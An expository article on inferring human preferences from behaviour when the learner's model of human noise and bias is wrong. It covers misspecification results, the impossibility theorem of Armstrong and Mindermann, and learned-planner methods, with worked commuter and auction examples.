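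Pitis describes an older remedy from economics, the *nested logit* model, which sorts similar options into groups and has one noise level for choosing a group and another for choosing within it. When the options are ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, the standard model gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability. If choices between groups are twice as noisy as choices within them, the paraphrases get 76%, and their share approaches 50% as that ratio grows. A ratio of about four would reproduce the 41% in the route study. Unlike the overall noise level, this ratio can be learned from choices alone, provided that the number of similar options varies and the learner knows which options belong together.

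## What does the learner converge to when the errors are systematic?

Errors that always push the same way can reverse the order of the inferred preferences, whereas a wrong noise level only changes their scale. Suppose the commuter finds the ring road one minute better than the bridge, with λ = 1, but a habit of driving over the bridge adds 2 to the log-odds of taking it. The log-odds for the ring road are then 1 − 2 = −1, so the commuter takes it on 27% of mornings.

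A learner that allows for noise but not for habits can explain this record only as a preference for the bridge, and its estimate tends to −1, meaning a preference worth one minute. After 1,000 mornings the 95% interval is about −1 ± 0.14, and the true value of +1 is 28 standard errors away. If the learner considers just two hypotheses, a one-minute preference for the ring road or a one-minute preference for the bridge, the odds in favour of the wrong one are on average about 100 to 1 after ten mornings and about 10²⁰⁰ to 1 after a thousand.

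If the size of the habit were known, the learner could correct its estimate by adding 2. But the record shows only the sum of preference and habit. Armstrong and Mindermann generalized this difficulty into an impossibility theorem in 2018.

### The closest fit

With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of a candidate reward r is lower than that of the real distribution of trajectories, P*, by KL(P*, P_r), where P_r is the distribution that r predicts. The estimate therefore converges to the reward whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour, even if no candidate produces P*. The lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (Stanford, 2016) derive this, assuming that the closest candidate is unique, and cite White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for the exact conditions. In his review of White's later monograph on the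 subject, Cosma Shalizi notes that the theory also covers dependent observations.

In the habit example, the smallest divergence is zero. A one-minute preference for the bridge predicts the mornings perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal a problem.

Now suppose the habit operates only in the morning. In the evening the commuter takes the ring road 73% of the time, as a one-minute preference predicts. The learner fits a single preference to both trips, but no single value matches both. With equal numbers of morning and evening trips, the closest fit is a preference of zero, or indifference. The true preference fits worse, with a divergence of 0.23 per trip against 0.11 for indifference.

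The estimate also depends on which trips are recorded. If 90% are morning trips, it tends to −0.78, and if 90% are evening trips, it tends to +0.78. The mix of situations affects only the speed of convergence when the model is true, but when the model is false it can also determine which road the learner infers the commuter prefers.

"Closest" here refers to predictions, and a reward can predict well while being badly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Suppose it gives the boring task a 99% chance every day. A second learner that infers the goal correctly, but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it, might give each day's actual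 choice a 94% chance. The first learner has the higher likelihood over the 100 days, even though it predicts the last day wrongly.

### How certain will the learner be?

The estimate's random error still shrinks as 1/√n, but around the wrong point. The usual formula for the standard error can also be off, because it assumes that the model is true. The correct version for independent observations is

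SE = √(variance of the slope / n) / (average curvature),

with the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood of one observation, both measured at the closest fit. Statisticians call it the *sandwich* formula. When the model is true, the variance and the curvature are equal, and the formula reduces to the one based on Fisher information.

If the commuter's record alternates strictly between mornings and evenings, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.063 after 1,000 trips, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is 0.056. If the commuter keeps to Monday's road all week, the usual formula understates the standard error by a factor of 2.2. Correcting the interval is worthwhile, but in the habit example the corrected interval would still be around −1.

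Bayesian learners converge to the same answer. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, among those the prior gives weight to. If the model is true and the record is long, the posterior is also approximately normal, and its width matches the sampling error of the estimate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that the width generally does not match when the model is false, so a 95% posterior interval need not contain even the closest fit 95% of the time.

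Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions of the theorem that assume a concave log-likelihood and log-prior instead of the usual smoothness conditions, and that hold whether or not the model is correct. The log-likelihood is concave when rewards are weighted sums of features and actions have deterministic outcomes. So on an ordinary road map, a learner whose model omits habits has a single-peaked posterior that, with enough data, is approximately normal and centred near the wrong answer.

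### Alice and the deadline

A graduate student loses sleep to finish a paper on time but misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, point out that a noise-only model can't explain which way the student went wrong. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Most people would guess the first, because they know people underestimate how long things take.

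In a related example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to do the task. Two learners try to infer R. One assumes that Alice is optimal apart from an unknown level of noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives effort today much more weight than the same effort tomorrow.

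On day 1 Alice waits. If she never erred, this would mean R is less than 1, because a task worth doing is best done immediately. The noise-only learner assigns a higher probability each day to Alice not caring about the task, and after six days that probability is very high. On day 9 she does it. If Alice rarely erred, she would have done the task on day 1 or not at all, so only a high noise level can explain the whole record. At that noise level her choices give almost no information about R, so the learner's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it was before day 1. The learner that allows for discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

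A simplified version with round numbers shows how the learner attributes unexpected behaviour to noise. Suppose R is 2.5 if Alice cares about the task and 0 if she doesn't. The reward arrives the day after she works, and shrinks by 0.02 for each day of delay. Alice is either precise, with λ = 0.02, or so noisy that she effectively tosses a coin each day. The noise-only learner starts with 25% on each of the four combinations. The second learner splits 90% of its prior equally among the same four combinations. It reserves the other 10% for precise people who weight a reward or cost t days away by 1/(1 + t) and don't foresee their own delays, split equally between those who care about the task and those who don't.

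| After | Probability that Alice cares, noise only | The same, with 10% for discounting |
|---|---|---|
| No observations | 50% | 50% |
| Waiting on day 1 | 34% | 36% |
| Waiting through day 3 | 11% | 21% |
| Waiting through day 6 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Waiting through day 8 | 0.4% | 14% |
| Working on day 9 | 50% | 99% |

By the end, the noise-only learner assigns a 99% probability to coin tossing. Watching more deadlines doesn't help. If Alice behaves the same way at twenty deadlines, the learner will be practically certain that she tosses coins, but will still assign a 50% probability to her caring.

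Discounting explains the record much better. On day 1, working immediately is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to a discounting Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.48/3 = 0.33. She plans to start tomorrow, and makes the same comparison every morning until the last day. With these discount weights, this explanation works only if R is between about 2.2 and 3. If Alice valued the task at 10, she would start on day 1, discounting or not. The 99% in the table therefore depends on the learner having considered a value of R in that range.

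### Modelling the bias

The discounting model comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). Its learner considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, noise level and discounting, and infers all four together.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes out to eat three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The visit counts suggest a preference for doughnuts, but on the trip to the café the person takes a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. The learner in the example gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and a higher one if its prior gives less weight to high noise. A learner whose model leaves out discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and has to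 treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. They count this as agreement with their model, but a sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split. Their other experiments support the approach better. After seeing evidence that the person usually preferred the café, 120 people rated explanations for single trips. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the person had given in to temptation or had avoided it.

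False beliefs cause similar problems. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes the person knew this infers that they wanted a walk. Forgetting can also look like a preference. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, model people whose memory decays as they navigate. In simulations, their method recovered how limited a person's memory was from fewer than 100 steps. The simulated people had exactly the kind of memory limit that the method is designed to estimate, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work for people with other limitations.

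Adding a bias to the model also makes the assumptions about noise more important. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person who has five days to complete a task and whose payoff from doing it varies randomly from day to day. An economist tries to infer the person's *present-bias factor*, the number by which the person multiplies all future payoffs. A factor of 1 means no bias, and this person's true factor is 1. The economist knows the exact probability of finishing on each day, the mean and standard deviation of the daily payoffs, and the correct long-run discount factor. The economist must assume only the shape of the payoff distribution, which is actually uniform.

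The table shows the best-fitting factor under each assumption, for a person who doesn't anticipate their own bias. The last column gives the average number of completed tasks needed to favour the true shape by odds of 100 to 1, calculated from the likelihoods Heidhues and Strack report.

| Assumed shape | Inferred present-bias factor | Tasks needed to detect the error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (true) | 1.00 | – |
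| Normal | 0.82 | Over 200,000 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | Over 150,000 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 29,000 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 1,000 |

The logistic shape gives the noisily rational formula for each day's choice. An economist who assumes this shape will conclude that a perfectly consistent person undervalues the future by a quarter, and will need an enormous record to notice the mistake. Heidhues and Strack also prove that an economist who assumes nothing about the shape can't learn anything about present bias from completion times alone.

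### Which wrong models are harmless?

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it would help to know which mistakes matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, precisely define what it means for a model to be robust to such mistakes. Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the person's real way of turning rewards into behaviour. The learner observes the policy g(R*) that the true reward R* produces, and infers a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is *ε-robust* to g if every such R is within a distance ε of R*, whatever the true reward is. The distance measures how differently the two rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to a maximum of 1.

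The definition also requires that the two models differ, that f can produce every policy that g can, and that any two rewards for which f gives the same policy are within ε of each other. In all but the simplest environments, the last requirement fails for small ε if the learner assumes perfect optimality, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

For the noisily rational models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when the person behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward is within ε of the true reward. The commuter with the bridge habit behaves like a noisily rational person with the opposite preference, which is at distance 1. A habit worth half a minute would be harmless for this commuter, since 1 − 0.5 is still positive, but it would reverse the preference of someone who likes the ring road by only a quarter of a minute.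 Because the definition covers every possible preference, no fixed habit is harmless by this standard, however weak.

The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the errors that noisily rational models do tolerate. A wrong noise level is the only harmless mistake if the learner needs the full ranking of policies, but a Boltzmann-rational learner that needs only the best policy can be wrong about much more. Suppose the commuter takes the better road 90% of the time at every junction, however much time it saves. A learner that assumes λ = 1 will infer that the better road saves 2.2 minutes at every junction. It will still plan the best route, but it can't tell a junction where a wrong turn adds ten minutes from one where it adds ten seconds.

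Mistakes about the discount factor are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the learner is not guaranteed to get within a distance of 0.5. The same is true if it is wrong about the transition probabilities. These results hold for nearly any behavioural model in common use, as long as actions affect what happens next.

The example of the commuter who works from home or at the office shows where the problem comes from. Suppose staying at home earns them 10 more a day than staying at the office. Leaving home earns 90 more than staying there, and going back earns 90 less than staying at the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, these differences cancel out, so the commuter is equally likely to stay or switch. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it may conclude that the commuter is indifferent. But at 0.89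 the real rewards favour the office by one unit a day, and a person with those rewards would choose the office 73% of the time.

This error grows with the size of the rewards that cancel. If all three differences are a tenth as large, the figure is 52.5% instead of 73%, and if they are ten times as large, it is almost 100%. The theorem covers all these cases because it puts no limit on the rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards in advance might restore a guarantee, as long as this doesn't also rule out the true reward.

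Their most general negative result is that no continuous behavioural model, which includes both noisily rational models, is robust to small arbitrary changes in the person's policy. Part of the reason is that the distance between preferences doesn't account for how much is at stake. A commuter who prefers the ring road by one second takes it on 50.4% of mornings, and one who prefers the bridge by one second takes the ring road on 49.6%. The two policies are nearly identical, but the preferences are at distance 1. Confusing these commuters would add a second to either one's trip, so the theorem is less of a problem for a learner judged by the consequences of its mistakes than for one that must find the correct ranking.

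### Do better models of people give better rewards?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result for continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal. For any finite record and any behavioural model the learner might use, they show that there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in every state and under every reward, but for whom the learner infers the wrong reward from that record. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible, even though each recorded action is the person's single most likely action.

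The proof designs the person around the record. Their behaviour follows the learner's model except at the exact pedal positions in the data, where the probability spikes. Each spike is so narrow that it barely affects the overall distribution. If the same person drove again, hardly any of their actions would land on the spikes, and the new record would look like ordinary behaviour under the model. So the theorem describes how a learner can respond to a particular finite record, not the limit as trajectories accumulate.

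The positive theorem requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downward in the reward parameters at a rate of at least c. With unlimited data the argument is short. Let w* be the true parameters and w̃ the learner's closest fit. The learner's loss rises from its minimum by at least c/2 times the squared distance, so

‖w̃ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) [KL(P*, P_w*) − KL(P*, P_w̃)] ≤ (2/c) KL(P*, P_w*).

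The divergence on the right measures how badly the learner's model would predict the person's behaviour if it were given the true reward. A better model of the person reduces this divergence, which tightens the bound on the error. A finite record also adds sampling error.

In the habit example, if the learner restricts the preference to between −1 and 1, c is 0.197. The divergence is 0.46, the bound is 4.7 and the actual squared error is 4. If the habit were worth 0.2 instead of 2, the divergence would be 0.0042, the bound 0.042 and the squared error 0.04. Because the bound limits the *squared* error, halving the error requires a model with about a quarter of the divergence.

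Log-concavity can fail in quite simple settings. Hong and colleagues give an example in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. As the parameter increases, the log-probability of going up falls and then rises, which a concave function can't do.

They also tested how the error behaves in small grid worlds, where a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. The learner had to infer the value of the goal and assumed neither bias. In all three grids, small differences between the real and assumed policies produced small errors in the inferred value.

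Hong and colleagues recorded ten human volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to work out where the pad was from their play. It made large errors when it assumed that they played near-optimally. The errors shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of a model trained to imitate the volunteers into this assumption.

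Getting the discount factor slightly wrong did little damage in these experiments, while Skalse and Abate prove that any mistake about it can be serious. The results are compatible because each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A learner that knows the rest of the reward can't confuse indifference with a large bonus and a large penalty that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing how policies rank.

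The objections are fair, but the experiments still matter when the reward can be described by a few well-chosen numbers. In that case, improving the learner's model of the person is likely to help. This isn't assured for a learner that allows every possible reward, even if its model is almost perfect.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

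Freedman and colleagues classify such mistakes by how the set of options the robot assumes relates to the real one, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They simulated demonstrations on four grids containing lava and measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one. Each row of the table covers 24 simulations.

| Options the robot assumes | Best option really available? | Mean regret |
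|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake typically didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the real set and the assumed one turns every loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero when both directions are equally likely. Regret can be negative because assuming the wrong set sometimes makes the robot more confident of the truth than the evidence justifies.

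The disastrous inferences happen when the person picks the least bad of several bad options and the robot assumes better ones were available. In one simulation, the person could demonstrate only two long routes through lava and chose the slightly better one. The robot assumed a set of routes that left out the worse one and included several shorter ones with less lava. The chosen route was the worst in that set, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

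Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the last row of the table less likely. But in the peanut example, the robot assumed a larger set than the shopper saw and still inferred the opposite of the truth, because the shopper had noticed only one packet.

With repeated choices, this kind of mistake may prevent the estimate from converging. Suppose a new tunnel would save the commuter ten minutes, but they have never heard of it. A learner that assumes they know about it will treat every morning they don't take it as evidence that they dislike it. After 1,000 such mornings, its lower limit on that dislike is 5.8 minutes, the same as for the tunnel the commuter really avoided, and every tenfold increase in the number of mornings adds another 2.3 minutes.

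## Could unlimited data separate preference from bias without assumptions?

A learner with the wrong model of a person's biases can converge to the wrong preference. Evans and colleagues had their learner infer discounting and false beliefs from the data as well, but it chose from a list of possible biases that they had written. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that without such a list, every preference remains possible, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

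### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes skill, habits and biases. Formally, a planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The learner knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it.

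The policy π covers every state, and a state can include everything that has happened so far, so π already contains the commuter's response to every road closure and every possible experiment. The learner can predict each trajectory before seeing it, so it learns nothing from more of them. Watching the person in a second environment can reduce the remaining ambiguity when the learner knows the behavioural model, but it can't help here because the learner doesn't know the model.

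The first theorem is that for every reward function R and every policy π, some planner maps R to π. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Suppose the only question is which of two roads is better, and the learner knows that the commuter always takes the ring road. Only four planners are possible.

| Planner | Choice if the ring road is better | Choice if the bridge is better |
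|---|---|---|
| Rational | Ring road | Bridge |
| Anti-rational | Bridge | Ring road |
| Always the ring road | Ring road | Ring road |
| Always the bridge | Bridge | Bridge |

Four of the eight combinations of planner and preference predict the ring road, and in two of those four the bridge is better. If the learner considers all four planners equally likely, whatever the preference, seeing the ring road chosen does not change its probability that the ring road is better. If it gives the rational planner 70% and the others 10% each, a starting probability of 50% rises to 80%. If it gives the anti-rational planner the 70% instead, the same starting probability falls to 20%. Seeing the ring road chosen on another thousand mornings would not change any of these results.

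Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself. The learner also needs a rule that connects behaviour to preferences, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that rule.

A learner that acts on a wrong guess can lose a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, some reward function makes the learner lose at least half of the largest possible loss. If the rewards for the two roads lie between −1 and 1, sending the commuter down the wrong one can lose as much as 2. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

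### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and a learner could do the same with planners and rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that three absurd explanations are then among the simplest for any person:

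- The person is fully rational. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The commuter wanted to miss every turning they missed.
- The person is fully anti-rational. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The commuter hates every turn they take.
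- The person is indifferent. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns the observed policy regardless.

These pairs are short because the policy is their only long part. Take any other pair that fits, including the correct one. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. If these steps add at most c bits to the program, then

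K(absurd pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c.

A similar trick reverses the correct reward function. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with R. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the pair containing the correct reward function and the pair containing its exact opposite are nearly equal in complexity.

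How much length the steps above add depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the single character "0" could stand for the correct pair, and every other pair could be enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the steps add at most some small c, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open question, so some of their claims are better established than others.

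| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner | Theorem |
| The three absurd pairs fit any policy | Theorem |
| The absurd pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair, and the correct pair is within c bits of its opposite | Theorem for languages in which the steps cost at most c bits |
| Ordinary programming languages meet that condition with a small c | Informal judgement |
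| The correct pair is clearly more complex than the absurd ones | Conjecture |

Even a small c can matter to a Bayesian learner. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. A prior based on a language with a built-in command for finding a maximum, but none for a minimum, might favour a rational commuter over an anti-rational one by those odds, while a language with only the minimum command might reverse them. A simplicity prior could therefore favour the right answer, but this would depend on the language, and no trajectory could correct a prior that favoured the wrong one.

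The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair correct if it agrees with human judgement about what counts as a mistake. Such a pair must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. Nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

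These are good reasons to think that the correct pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest description of that behaviour may well involve something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, in which case the correct pair could be as short as any other. The opposite pair would still be within c bits of it in length.

Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. If the learner also penalises long running times, the indifferent pair still incurs little penalty because its planner never uses the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a commuter is indifferent in the morning and fully rational in the evening.

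### The chocolate auction

Armstrong's *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021) gives a more realistic example. A buyer bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules reward honest bids. Before each sale, the announcer mentions the number 60 or 0, then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". The learner knows all the bids the buyer would make:

| Number mentioned | Bid for milk ("sweet") | Bid for dark ("sour") |
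|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The number raises or lowers the bid by €10. This may be *anchoring*, a bias towards numbers one has just heard, or the buyer may get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to that number.

The higher bids for milk chocolate have three possible explanations. The buyer may value milk at €40 and dark at €30. The buyer may instead value dark at €40 and milk at €30, but have a bias that adds €10 to a bid when the chocolate is called "sweet" and removes €10 when it is called "sour". Or the buyer may prefer dark but actually enjoy any chocolate more when someone calls it sweet.

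Combining these explanations with the two for the number gives six accounts of the same bids, and choosing one takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids don't contain. The choice affects what a friend should buy the bidder as a present. If the words only bias the bids, the friend should buy dark chocolate, even though the bids for milk were higher.

Another test is to let the buyer choose the number. Armstrong suggests that a buyer who enjoys naming prices near the number would pick 0, while one who wants to avoid anchoring would pick their own valuation. If the buyer picks their valuation, enjoyment of naming nearby prices can't be the complete explanation. But the learner can keep this explanation by adding a second preference, for naming one's true valuation when asked to choose a number.

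The second taste looks contrived to us because, according to Armstrong, we already assume that people want money, don't much care which euro they spend, and can either recognise anchoring or think the number irrelevant. Those assumptions are true, but a learner can't infer them from the bids. Armstrong also claims that full rationality looks simpler relative to the truth as we consider more situations. That claim depends on the unproven conjecture about complexity, but the possibility of adding another taste does not.

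### What an experiment can settle

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a version of this problem for people who are learning from experience. Suppose the ring road gets the commuter to work on time on 80% of mornings and the bridge on 60%, but the commuter registers only half of the punctual arrivals. The roads then seem to succeed 40% and 30% of the time. An unbiased commuter in a city where those are the true rates, with the same initial beliefs and the same way of choosing, would produce exactly the same distribution of choices over any number of mornings. A learner that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which commuter it is watching. (If it could also see the arrival times, it could tell them apart.)

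Experiments can help detect *confirmation bias*, in which people discount bad news about an option they already believe in. Biechy and colleagues let the learner make the user's chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types with about 95% accuracy. When users could leave the failing option, it took 27 rounds.

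The same test does not work for the commuter who overlooks punctual arrivals. That commuter registers every delay correctly, so forced delays affect them and their unbiased counterpart in the same way.

Biechy and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only within the assumed set of models, and that habits and changing goals could also explain real choices. A commuter who stays on a jammed road for the view would fail the test for confirmation bias. The researchers also consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes outside a simulation.

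### Why imitation doesn't need the answer, but improvement does

If every pair predicts the same behaviour, a learner that only has to predict or copy a person can use any of them. The difficulty arises when the learner has to do better than the person. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he writes, working out what the person wants is an open problem.

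A perfectly accurate model of the commuter who crosses the bridge out of habit will reproduce that habit. To improve on the commuter's choices, a navigation app needs an *error model*, which specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help here, because a model that treats the bridge trips as mistakes can predict the same trips as one that treats them as preferences.

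Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A driver's goal is fairly obvious, and most mistakes are easy to recognise. In city design, people may disagree about whether a choice was a mistake even after seeing the result.

### Assumptions that most people share

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the impossibility theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong points out that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias, and nobody argues that people value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard.

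Perhaps a learner needs only a few assumptions. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label some examples of biases and preferences, and those labels allow the learner to interpret everything else written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences don't form two natural groups. Anchoring, for example, would work much like a taste and have little in common with hindsight bias. The learner would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors on cases unlike them.

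There is some evidence for both scenarios. Horter and colleagues used a language model to detect biased judgements, and it reliably identified most kinds of bias but did badly on a few.

Some assumptions give strong results without any labels. Laidlaw and Russell recover a doctor's preference exactly by assuming that the doctor uses the best decision rule available. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves guarantees for people whose mistakes fade with experience, though it also finds settings where no guarantee is possible.

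*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the economists' approach with IRL and argues that both need strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about rewards and beliefs. It adds that both can accurately predict behaviour in new situations when those assumptions are roughly right. A failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but a successful one can't separate the correct pair from its opposite, which predicts the same behaviour everywhere.

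### Learning the planner from tasks with known goals

Another approach is to watch people pursue goals that the learner already knows, work out how they plan, and use the result to infer goals it doesn't know. Shah and colleagues tested this in simulation, assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a person who always maximises R behaves like one who always minimises −R. So they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

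The learner represented the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. When some rewards were known, it first trained the network to predict behaviour from those rewards. It then fixed the network and adjusted the unknown rewards until the predicted behaviour matched the real behaviour. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network on a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

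The tests used 14 × 14 grids and twelve simulated people. Six were noise-free: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each learner received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the known-rewards learner also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows averages over the twelve people. The middle column shows the reward collected by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

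| What the learner assumed | Reward collected | Actions predicted correctly in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% | 60% |
| Person close to optimal | 86.4% | 61% |
| Person noisily rational | 79.7% | 59% |
| Person optimal | 67.0% | 59% |
| Only that the planner stays the same | 2.6% | 69% |

The learner in the last row adjusted the planner and the rewards together from a random start. It predicted behaviour better than any other learner, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

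The learned planners also lost some reward because the network planned only approximately. For the optimal person, an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour collected 98% of the reward, against about 87% with the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning the bias. Their results support this for the six noise-free people, since the exact algorithm collected more reward than the learned planners for each of them. But it did so badly with some of the noisy people that it averaged only 72% over all twelve.

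*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximate planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The paper proves that, as labelled examples increase, the inferred reward converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. A learner that plans with this average does as well as the behaviour allows. The theorem requires a sufficiently flexible network, successful training, and new behaviour from the same distribution as the labelled examples. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the method came close to the maximum for all twelve simulated people.

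The method also worked when the behaviour wasn't an attempt at the task. A simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. The method inferred rewards from these gestures, and a robot trained on those rewards moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average. A robot trained on the true rewards moved it 90% of the way, and ordinary imitation made no progress.

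This is the most convincing reply to the impossibility theorem, but the labels supply the missing assumption. The method used 1,280 tasks with known rewards, each with 10,000 labelled states. In a similar experiment with misleading demonstrations, the figure fell from 78% to 2% when there were 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. Simulators provide the true rewards, but Schwarzer and colleagues leave open what to do when someone has to estimate them. If the people labelling the commuter's trips mistake the bridge habit for a preference, the learner will converge to the same mistake. Even if researchers assign the goals, people may plan differently for an assigned goal than for one of their own.

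### What people say, and what happens in their heads

Asking the commuter would not remove the need for assumptions, because speaking is a kind of behaviour and a complete policy already includes the answer to every question. The learner would still have to assume something about when people are honest and know what they want. Armstrong extends the point to the behaviour and writings of all humans. A learner could treat everyone as fully rational and every text as something its author wanted to write, much as we might read a dishonest politician's speech.

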